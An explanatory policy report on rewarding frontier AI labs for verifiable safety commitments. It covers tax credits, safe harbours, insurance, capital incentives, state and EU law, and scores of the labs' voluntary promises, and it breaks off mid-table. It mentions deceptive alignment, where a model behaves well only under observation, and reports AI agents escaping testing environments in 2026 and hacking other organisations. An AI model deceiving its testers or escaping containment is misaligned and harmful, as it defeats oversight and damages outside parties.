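# Financial incentives for frontier AI labs to adopt verifiable safety commitments

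## What is being offered, to whom, and for what

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawyers, insurers and policy researchers have proposed rewarding these companies for safety commitments that outsiders can check. Depending on the proposal, the reward is protection from lawsuits, cheaper insurance, cheaper or faster capital, tax relief or government contracts. In every proposal, a lab names a safety measure, lets an outside body check it, and receives something worth money if it passes.

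Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" in *Catalytic Regulation*. A lab would submit its model to a certifier, who would examine how well the model withstands inputs designed to make it misbehave, how far people can interpret its reasoning, and what safeguards it has against misuse. If the model passed, its customers would get a tax reduction worth a percentage of what they spent on it, which Arbel illustrates with 10%. At that rate, a business paying $1 million a year for a certified model would owe $100,000 less in tax, and a rival lab without the certificate would have to cut its price by a tenth to match. The lab would receive no direct payment, but would benefit by attracting customers.

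The proposal then depends on the certificate. Arbel concedes that nobody may yet have a comprehensive set of criteria, and would start with common-sense requirements and revise them once or twice a year. "Deceptive alignment", one item on the list, shows how hard that could be. It means that a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other ends, so a test would miss it almost by definition.

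### The rewards

Legal protection usually means a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for failing to take reasonable care. A strong safe harbour would block the suit, while a milder one creates a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the firm took reasonable care unless the person suing proves otherwise. The best-known attempt is California's SB 813, a bill to protect developers certified by a private body. The value of such protection depends on the lawsuits it prevents, so a lab that expects to win in court anyway has little reason to do real safety work to get it.

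Smaller AI companies already adopt safeguards in exchange for insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, trace this arrangement to late 2023, when Microsoft promised to cover customers against copyright claims arising from its Copilot tools. OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months, and smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could make credible promises too. A vendor that wants large corporate customers now needs cover, and to get it must install the safeguards the insurer requires. For frontier systems, Trout and colleagues admit, a critical part is missing because nobody can model the risk well enough to price it. All three work for or advise a start-up that develops standards and audits for AI insurance, so this admission deserves more weight than their enthusiasm for the idea. The labs could also insure one another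 through a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders.

Cheaper capital would lower the return that a lab must pay lenders and shareholders. If a lender charged half a percentage point less to a lab that passed a yearly safety audit, the lab would save $50 million a year on $10 billion of debt. Faster capital means that an investor hands over the next instalment sooner once the lab has passed. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) lists preferential access to capital among the likely rewards for reaching the market first, so investors who paid for caution would be competing with others who pay for speed.

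Governments could also offer rewards. Arbel calls a bundle of these rewards "catalytic regulation". The case for it is partly political, because mandates have little support in Washington, while tax credits impose no compliance costs and do not require senators to restrict American companies. Besides the usage credit, the bundle includes a tax credit for safety research and an "AI Safety Charter", which would give firms that showed safety leadership priority in federal purchasing, quicker security clearances and access to government data. Arbel also wants medals and public rankings, on the theory that researchers compete at least as hard for status as for money.

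The research credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies tax relief for work on rare diseases. Those companies were not short of money, but in Arbel's account the credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and a rich AI lab might respond the same way when its research director decides who gets the next cluster of chips.

Safety research is hard to distinguish from ordinary product development, which Arbel calls the most serious objection. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. Arbel answers that audits would help, and that it would be irrational for a lab to build an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. This seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because a lab doesn't need to divert anything when it can easily relabel work it was going to do anyway.

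### What makes a commitment verifiable

"We take security seriously" is so vague a promise that no conduct would clearly break it. A published policy is more specific. It might state who may handle a lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it) and how often managers review that access. Outsiders can compare this year's policy with last year's and complain if it gets weaker, but they cannot see whether anyone follows it.

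A verifiable commitment is precise enough, and comes with enough access, that an outsider can tell whether the lab kept it. To make a verifiable commitment about the same weights, the lab would name a security standard, hire an independent firm to test its defences against that standard every year, and let the firm publish the result. A precise pledge is not enough without access. OpenAI once pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team but, according to Arbel, gave the team 1% to 2%. Outsiders could not measure how the company used its computers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants government-backed checks, argues that without outside assurance the minimum standard for frontier safety consists of "developer-made promises".

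A lab can also engage in compliance theatre, which means meeting the letter of a check without lowering the risk that the check is meant to measure. In the security example, the lab might harden the servers that the auditor visits but leave copies of the weights on machines outside the audit's scope. It would then receive a genuine certificate even though the weights were no harder to steal.

### How a reward can miss its target

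Even when the check is honest, moral hazard can waste the reward, because people have less incentive to be careful when someone else bears the loss. A lab with generous insurance or a safe harbour has less to fear from an accident. Insurers try to counter this by charging riskier clients more. Friedman suggests that a mutual insurer for AI firms could sell basic cover to members that meet minimum standards and further layers of cover to those that do more.

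A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could cause, so liability for the rest does not deter it. Friedman gauges the possible damages by Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. A lab with $500 billion could pay about 3% of the pandemic's cost, and the victims would bear the rest. Friedman points out that this is moral hazard, with the public as the unwilling insurer. Because a lab can lose no more than it has, legal protection against liability for the worst accidents is worth far less to it than those accidents would cost everyone else.

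Additionality is the share of the rewarded behaviour that would not have happened without the reward. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) tries to secure it with a 25% tax credit for AI security research, on condition that a firm's spending exceeds the previous year's. If a lab's spending rose from $100 million to $120 million, a credit on the whole sum would cost the government $30 million, while a credit on the increase alone would cost $5 million. Even the smaller credit could have no effect, because a company whose entire budget is growing fast would probably have spent the extra $20 million anyway.

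### What large developers must already do

A reward cannot add what the law already requires. As of December 2026, the legal minimum for a large developer comes mainly from California, New York and the European Union.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the chance that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The company must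 also publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

A lab can therefore no longer offer to publish a framework in return for a financial incentive. Even before the law, such an incentive would have changed little, because the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, according to the legislature's findings. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise describes much of the law as codifying practices those companies claimed to follow. The difference now is that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

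The lab decides what its framework contains. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire one. The developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The theft of model weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab that accepted a fixed security standard, gave up the right to loosen it unilaterally, and disclosed every theft would be offering much more than California requires. The statute also leaves existing rights to sue intact, so legislators can still offer labs protection from lawsuits in exchange for such commitments.

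New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. One amendment defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk lists the main remaining differences: New York allows 72 hours for incident reports, makes large developers file ownership details and pay towards the cost of supervision, raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations, and, unlike California, has no whistleblower protections. The state is still setting up enforcement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the registration portal opened on 10 November and that the new enforcement unit was hiring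 a week later.

Neither state requires an outside audit. Illinois will, under its SB 315, from 2028.

The European Union's penalties are heavier than the American ones. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. It also requires them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is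 €300 million. An EU proposal to postpone parts of the Act concerns "high-risk" uses of AI and does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The reach of the powers is in dispute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations but had so far sent only requests for information. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during testing. California's reporting duty might not have applied either, because its loss-of-control clause requires a death or an injury. If those readings are right, containing models during testing is one of the more valuable things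 a reward could still buy.

The American part of the minimum could also shrink. There is no equivalent federal law, and although labs can submit models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* stresses that they can walk away at any time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would create a federal duty of care and a power to block releases. The House draft would increase what a reward could add, while the Senate draft might leave less for a reward to add than there is now.

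### Evidence in place of a trial

No frontier lab has yet gone through a full scheme, with a stated measure, an outside check backed by real access, and a reward that the lab loses if it fails. Researchers therefore can't compare labs that had the reward with labs that did not, and must use other evidence. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a reward should change a lab's behaviour, but not the size of the change. The labs' record on unrewarded promises gives a baseline. Bills such as SB 813 show what legislators were willing to trade, and the insurance and capital markets show what is for sale today. Only other industries, including nuclear power and cybersecurity, have run rewarded safety programmes long enough for researchers to count accidents, and their hazards were mostly better understood than those of frontier AI.

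## Economic theory: when a reward changes what a lab does

Suppose a government, insurer or lender offers a lab a reward for a safety measure. The lab can decline, do the work, or fake the work and collect the reward. Comparing what each choice pays gives a rough idea of how large the reward must be and how often a checker must catch cheating.

### Joining and cheating

Let R be the reward and c the cost of complying honestly, including the auditor's fee, the engineers' time and any profit the lab loses because the work delays a product. The lab gains by complying only if R is at least c, which economists call the participation condition.

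Faking costs a smaller amount, f. The checker catches a faking lab with probability q, and the lab then loses the reward and pays a fine, F. An honest lab ends up with R − c. A faking lab ends up, on average, with (1 − q)R − qF − f. Honesty pays at least as well when

q(R + F) ≥ c − f.

The left side is the average penalty for faking, including the lost reward, and the right side is the money that faking saves.

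A hypothetical lab can get a $250 million reward by spending $100 million to comply or $10 million to fake compliance. It gains by complying, but faking would save it $90 million. If a lab caught faking loses the reward but pays no fine, the checker must catch at least 36% of cheats to deter it, because 36% of $250 million is $90 million. Adding a fine of $250 million halves the required rate to 18%. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation of SB 53, would leave it at almost 36%.

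Much of the deterrent in this example comes from losing the reward. If a lab could keep the money after being caught, and there were no fine, no detection rate would make honesty more profitable than cheating. A scheme can also exclude cheats from later rounds. An honest lab in the example clears $150 million a year, so two further years of exclusion would raise the cost of getting caught to $550 million, and a detection rate of about 16% would be enough to deter cheating. An insurer or lender could impose exclusion by contract, without waiting for a legislature to create a fine.

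A small reward with weak checks can be worse than no reward. If the reward were only $60 million, no lab would spend $100 million to earn it honestly. But if checkers caught only one cheating lab in ten, a lab that cheated would make $44 million on average, so only cheating labs would join.

Checkers also sometimes fail an honest lab by mistake. If this happens with probability p, the condition becomes (q − p)(R + F) ≥ c − f. When p is 10%, the required detection rate in the example without a fine rises from 36% to 46%. This is a serious problem for AI because some tests may not distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when observed. In that case, q and p are nearly equal, and no reward a government could afford would make honest work pay better than faking.

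The participation condition also affects additionality, the extra safety work that a reward produces. A lab that already does most of the work might need to spend only $10 million more to qualify, while a careless rival might need to spend $400 million. A reward of $250 million would attract only the first lab, so the funder would pay $250 million for $10 million of extra safety work at the company that needed it least.

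### What a large lab would gain and lose

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The table uses a lab of that size for scale. All the other inputs are assumptions, none taken from a company's accounts.

| Item | Assumption | Effect on the lab in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper insurance | 20% off a $15 million premium | gains $3 million |
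| Cheaper debt | 0.25 percentage points off $100 billion of debt | gains $250 million |
| Legal protection | removes a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion judgment | gains $500 million |
| Audit and related work | same cost as in the example above | loses $100 million |
| One 60-day delay, counted as revenue | loses 10% of revenue for 60 days | forgoes about $1.1 billion |
| The same delay, counted as profit | 50% margin on the lost sales | forgoes about $550 million |

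The delay figures are calculated from quarterly revenue. A lab that takes in $17 billion in 92 days takes in about $11 billion in 60 days, and a tenth of that is $1.1 billion. The lab would save the cost of serving the missing customers, so lost profit is a better measure than lost revenue if the assumed margin is right. That margin applies only to the lost sales, but Anthropic as a whole made an operating loss that quarter, as Nolan reports.

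The three rewards total $753 million, which easily covers the audit. The cheaper debt alone would cover it. Adding the delay raises the cost of compliance to about $650 million on the profit measure. The rewards cover that only if they include the legal protection, because without it they total $253 million. If the delay costs $1.1 billion, all three rewards together are not enough.

The insurance discount is tiny, and changing the premium would not make it much larger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts typical premiums for technology liability policies at 0.3% to 3% of the maximum payout. At the top rate, $15 million buys $500 million of cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI risks, so $15 million would buy only $150 million to $250 million of cover. Trout expects insurers to offer far less than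 $2 billion of catastrophic cover unprompted, but even if a lab bought that much at 10%, a 20% discount would save it only $40 million.

The result therefore depends mostly on the legal protection, which is also the most speculative number in the table. If the yearly chance of the $50 billion judgment is 0.1%, the protection is worth $50 million and the package no longer covers the audit and the full 60-day delay. The protection's value also depends on its scope. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that labs which opt into private certification be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. If misuse accounted for half of the expected judgments, this protection would be worth $250 million, and the package would fall about $150 million short of the cost of an audit plus a delay.

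A delay also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose an honest test would reveal a fault that takes 60 days to fix, but the lab could hide the fault and release on time. Faking the test would save about $640 million, so even with the whole $753 million at stake, the checker would have to catch 85% of cheats to deter it. Suppose instead that the lab promises to wait 60 days before release, whatever the tests find. Anyone can see whether it waits, and cheating on the tests during the wait would save only the original $90 million. A detection rate of 12% would then be enough, even though the fixed wait would cost the lab about as much as the delay to fix the fault.

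Victims bear the cost of legal protection, even though it requires no government spending. The $500 million is the compensation they would otherwise have received, on average, each year. A lender or insurer that has judged the risk correctly can offer a safer lab a discount because that lab will cost it less. A legal shield, however, is worth the same to a lab whether or not the lab has become safer.

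### Why labs take too little care

How much a reward can increase a lab's care depends on why the lab was taking too little. Trout's article has the most developed framework for this question. The framework is about insurance, but much of it applies to other rewards. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.

Trout starts from an ideal world in which firms are perfectly rational and courts make them pay for all the harm they cause. Such a firm keeps spending on precautions until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. Real firms stop too early because of what Trout calls distortions, such as pressure from rivals, overconfidence or the hope of a government bailout.

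Insurance creates moral hazard, but it also gives the insurer reasons to prevent accidents. The insurer can inspect the firm, charge more for risky conduct, refuse cover or pay for safety research. When prevention outweighs moral hazard, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect. For example, if cover made a lab careless enough to add $100 million a year in expected harm, and the insurer's demands removed $180 million, the net regulatory effect would be $80 million. If the demands removed only $60 million, the public would be better off without the insurance.

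An insurer cannot improve on a firm that already takes the right amount of care, so under this framework insurance can help most with accidents where ordinary incentives are weakest. Trout argues that these are rare disasters that harm people who are not customers. A business whose systems crash because of a faulty coding agent can switch to another supplier, which gives the lab a reason to fix the fault even if nobody sues, but outsiders cannot put that pressure on the lab. Trout's example, published in December 2025, was a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did something close to this the following summer.

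A lab that develops a new safety technique pays the whole cost up front, and its rivals can then copy much of it for free, which weakens the incentive to do safety research. Overconfidence is another problem, because the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably, as Trout notes, the one that most underestimates the danger.

An overconfident lab should also respond more to a guaranteed reward than to protection against a loss it thinks is unlikely. If the true yearly chance of a $50 billion judgment is 1% but the lab's founder believes it is 0.1%, the founder will value a legal shield worth $500 million a year at only $50 million. A lower interest rate is worth the same to the founder however likely the judgment seems.

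### Whether labs could pay for a disaster

Trout no longer thinks judgment-proofness is the main reason that labs take too little care, at least for the major developers. Lawyers who write about AI risk have often held that view. Trout considers whether each company could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many of the start-ups plausibly could not, judging by their finances in mid-2025.

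Those finances are out of date. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of about $2 billion, but the company took in more than eight times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The increase strengthens Trout's conclusion because higher revenue makes a $20 billion judgment easier to survive, although revenue is not spare cash, especially for a company with an operating loss.

Trout also asks readers to imagine that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, or even $80 billion. Trout doubts either would behave much differently. This appeal to intuition proves little by itself, but it identifies a weakness in the simple theory, which assumes that a firm cares only about the assets it has now. Founders also care about future profits, control of their companies and winning.

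Friedman takes the opposite view and lists judgment-proofness first among the causes of underinvestment in safety. Much of the disagreement arises because they consider accidents of different sizes. Friedman has pandemics in mind, while Trout considers only losses that insurers could cover. Weil, a law professor, argues in the magazine Noema that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. At an assumed $1 million per death, the damages would be $1 trillion. Trout seems right about a $20 billion accident and Friedman about a $1 trillion one, so a policy meant for trillion-dollar accidents cannot rely on Trout's finding.

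The same distinction makes a legal shield a stronger reward for rich labs than for poor ones. A lab that could pay the whole $50 billion judgment in the table would value protection from it at $500 million a year. A start-up that could pay only $5 billion would value the same protection at $50 million a year, because it has only $5 billion to lose.

Friedman's remedy is shared residual liability. If a lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier labs would have to pay the rest. Suppose a lab with $100 billion caused $400 billion of damage. Three rivals with risk shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would pay $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion. The idea comes from American state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of a failed insurer.

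The aim is to give labs a reason to watch one another. If the rival with the largest share thought such a disaster had a 0.1% chance each year, its expected bill would be $150 million a year, and it would gain from paying for inspections or sharing a safety technique. Friedman would limit moral hazard by making the responsible lab spend everything it has before the others pay anything. But that rule could destroy a lab close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful buyer take its assets. Friedman therefore considers softer versions, including one in which the rivals' payments are loans that the lab must repay.

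One weakness of the scheme is how it would measure risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue, under which a careful lab would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. The scheme would reward care directly only if the formula gave credit for safety measures that somebody had checked.

Trout has a different objection, that labs may ignore a charge they would pay only after a disaster. American nuclear operators faced a similar shared charge from 1975, but built an effective system of mutual oversight only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout prefers that labs pay premiums in advance.

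### Racing

Both writers agree that competition makes labs take less care. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but none will slow down alone.

Suppose two equal labs are each deciding whether to delay a release for $100 million of safety work. A lab that waits alone loses $550 million of profit to its rival. Each delay also makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which is worth $150 million to each lab. If both wait, neither loses profit to the other, and each ends up $200 million better off than if neither had waited. But whatever its rival does, each lab is $500 million better off releasing at once, so both release.

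In this example, a reward of $253 million, the value of the earlier package without legal protection, would not persuade either lab to wait, but the full $753 million would persuade both. A cheaper solution is a promise that binds each lab only if its rival makes it too. A lab that refused to sign would gain no advantage, because its rival could then release too, so both would do better by signing even without a reward. The labs would still need a way to check on each other. They might also worry about competition law, although Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

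Cheaper insurance does little to slow a race between labs. Trout points out that a perfectly fair premium leaves a firm facing the same trade-off as before, because the premium replaces the losses the firm would have expected to pay. An insurer changes the race only when it does something more, such as refusing to cover any lab that skips a certain test. Since an insurer doesn't care which of its clients wins, it can hold all of them to the same minimum standard.

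These sums may be too small if the labs think they are competing for something much larger than next quarter's sales. Trout argues that industry leaders appear to believe the first company to build artificial general intelligence could shape humanity's future. Even in purely commercial terms, if a 60-day delay reduced a lab's chance of winning a $500 billion prize by one percentage point, it would cost the lab $5 billion on average, more than six times the whole package of rewards. A lab that saw the race this way might still accept an audit or a security standard, which need not slow it down, but would refuse to delay.

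### How legal immunity weakens the other rewards

The $753 million total assumes that a lab can collect all three rewards at once, but legal protection would reduce the value of the other two. Companies buy liability insurance because they might lose a lawsuit. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments by two lawyers on a draft state report, argues that a company with no prospect of liability has no reason to insure against it. A law that forced the company to buy insurance anyway would not help much, because the premiums would no longer track the risk.

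In the earlier example of a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion judgment, an insurer that could cover the whole loss would have to charge about $500 million a year, before its own costs. If a $100 million safety measure halved the risk, the premium would fall by $250 million, and the lab would buy the measure. Under complete immunity, the insurer would expect to pay nothing with or without the measure. The premium would no longer depend on the lab's safety, and the lab would save $100 million by not buying the measure.

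Immunity would also give lenders less reason to care about a lab's safety. A careless lab is a bad borrower partly because a huge court judgment could leave it unable to repay its debts. If the lab is immune, a lender gains less from a safety audit and should offer a smaller discount for one. Some discount might remain, because accidents could still drive away customers or provoke regulators.

Shared residual liability would fail for the same reason. Friedman acknowledges that it depends on courts holding labs liable, since rivals have no liability to share if nobody can successfully sue a lab.

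A narrower shield would weaken insurance less. Protection limited to misuse by customers, as in Ball's proposal, would leave insurers with a reason to price other accidents, including escapes during testing. A rebuttable presumption would make lawsuits harder to win but would not end them. Both versions are worth less to the lab, so legislators who want to offer legal protection and keep insurance useful have to accept a smaller reward.

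Insurance may reward safety poorly even when liability is intact. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from frontier AI agents falls under general policies that were not written for it and whose premiums don't account for it. An insurer that hasn't priced the risk cannot offer an accurate discount for reducing it.

An insurer also pays for lawsuits, which are not the same as harm. Trout calls this difference the source of the worst failures of regulation by insurance. If a $1 million legal strategy would reduce expected payouts as much as a $20 million safety measure, an insurer that cares only about money will choose the legal strategy. Lawyers might advise the lab not to record what it knows about a fault, which would make the next accident more likely.

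The usual legal standard, negligence, adds to the problem. Courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered every frontier lab could reduce its payouts by keeping normal practice undemanding. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, because legal manoeuvring then achieves less. A safe harbour based on a certificate has the opposite effect, since it gives lawyers another document to rely on.

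Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that lawsuits are inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects make matters worse, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks before any harm occurs. If this is right, legislators would give up less by trading liability for other checks, but only if those checks were strong enough to replace it.

### Paying for what can be measured

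A reward can reduce safety even if every lab is honest and every auditor is competent. The reason comes from a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on workers who divide their effort between several tasks. In the simplest version, the worker has two tasks and minds only the total effort, so the worker spends each additional hour on whichever task pays more. If the employer can measure only one task and pays a bonus for it, the worker moves effort away from the other.

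Suppose the worker puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂). The employer pays b₁ per unit of t₁ and b₂ per unit of t₂. The worker will divide effort between the tasks only if b₁ and b₂ are equal. If the employer can't measure the second task, b₂ is zero, and any positive b₁ drives t₂ to zero. When the employer needs both tasks done, a flat salary can be best, provided the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus. For example, when a school pays teachers by test scores, they teach less of everything the tests leave out.

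For a frontier lab, the measured task might be resisting a published set of attacks, and the unmeasured task might be searching for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Consider a hypothetical lab with 100 safety researchers, split evenly between the two tasks. If protection equals the square root of the product of the two headcounts, each kind of work is of little use without the other, and the even split gives a protection level of 50. A reward for passing the published tests then leads the lab to move 30 people from the search to the tests, leaving 80 on the tests and 20 on the search. Protection falls to 40, although the lab now has 60% more people on the work the auditor can see.

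The outcome depends on whether the lab must take those 30 people from the search. If it could hire 30 new researchers instead, it would have 80 on the tests and 50 on the search, and protection would rise to about 63. A large lab has money to hire, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, and so are the chips they need for their experiments. The shift of effort is therefore a bigger danger for measures that compete for the same few specialists than for measures such as physical security, where a lab can hire a contractor.

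Liability partly corrects the problem, because a court considers the harm and not only the items on a checklist. A lab that might have to pay for an unforeseen failure has some reason to look for such failures in advance, so liability keeps b₂ above zero. A safe harbour tied to a checklist both raises b₁ and lowers b₂, which is the worst combination for the unmeasured work. Weil and Arnold reach the same conclusion without the model, warning that protecting labs in return for transparency and outside verification would greatly reduce their incentive to take any precaution that the rules do not expressly require.

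An auditor could reduce the distortion by drawing unannounced tests from a large and changing pool, which would give the lab a reason to prepare for more kinds of failure. But changing tests are harder to calibrate, so the auditor would probably fail more honest labs by mistake. By the earlier formula, for each additional percentage point of honest labs that fail, the auditor must catch another percentage point of the cheating labs.

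## The record of promises made without a reward

Since 2023, frontier labs have made many safety promises without being paid to. How well they kept those promises is the baseline for judging the effect of a reward, but that baseline is imprecise because the researchers who scored the labs could mostly see only what the companies chose to publish.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who found faults, and report on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House attached no penalties and created no way to monitor what the companies did.

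*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Wang, Huang and colleagues in October 2025, was the first comprehensive check. The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to empower "trust and safety teams", and the researchers had to decide that this meant naming such a team and giving it adequate resources or authority.

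OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average was 54% according to the published paper's abstract and 53.3% according to its results section. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Google and Amazon met one, and the other 11 companies met none. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores add up to 8 points out of 48, which is 17%.)

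Companies did well on promises that suited them commercially. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and eight companies showed no evidence of rewarding outsiders for finding faults in their AI systems. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but half of the companies made no models that generate these and so met the promise automatically.

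A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone. This matters most for weight security, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Some of the 11 companies with no points also develop few models themselves, and may have few valuable weights to protect. A point can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI ranked first although, by Arbel's account, its safety team received little of the computing power it had been promised. That pledge was not among the eight assessed.

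The study covers only companies that signed, so it has no comparison group, and it does not compare each company before and after signing. The automated part of the search covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures, so companies may have earned some points for work that was already under way. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the companies that signed first had the least to change, and a voluntary reward scheme would probably attract the same companies first.

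### The Seoul commitments

A later set of promises was easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Sixteen developers signed, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

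The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the newest scoring in July, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed. By early June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, five of them had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai had not. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress, but Anthropic's rating is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

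Publishing a framework does not commit a company to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires. The researchers also concede that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

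Inexperience does not explain all of the gap, however. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Neither measure needs a scientific breakthrough or a large budget. But an executive who can stop a release takes power away from the people who now decide, and that may deter companies more than the salary does.

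The wording of the frameworks makes them hard to enforce. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to what their competitors were doing. A lab that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Such a fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and a reward for following their own frameworks would do the same, so a funder would have to specify what the companies must promise.

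### The AI Safety Index

The Seoul promise is only one of 37 indicators in the July index. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an F is 0, a C is 2 and an A is 4. The table compares the results with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

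| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
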